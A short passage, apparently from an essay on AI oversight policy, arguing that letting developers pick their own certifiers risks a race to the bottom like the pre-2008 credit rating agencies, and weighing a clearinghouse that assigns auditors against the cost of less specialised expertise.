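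Competition among certifiers is risky if developers choose their own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top rating. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but assigning the auditor, as the clearinghouse would, more directly removes the temptation to be lenient to win business. However, the developer would sometimes get an auditor who knows its technology less well than the one it would have picked.
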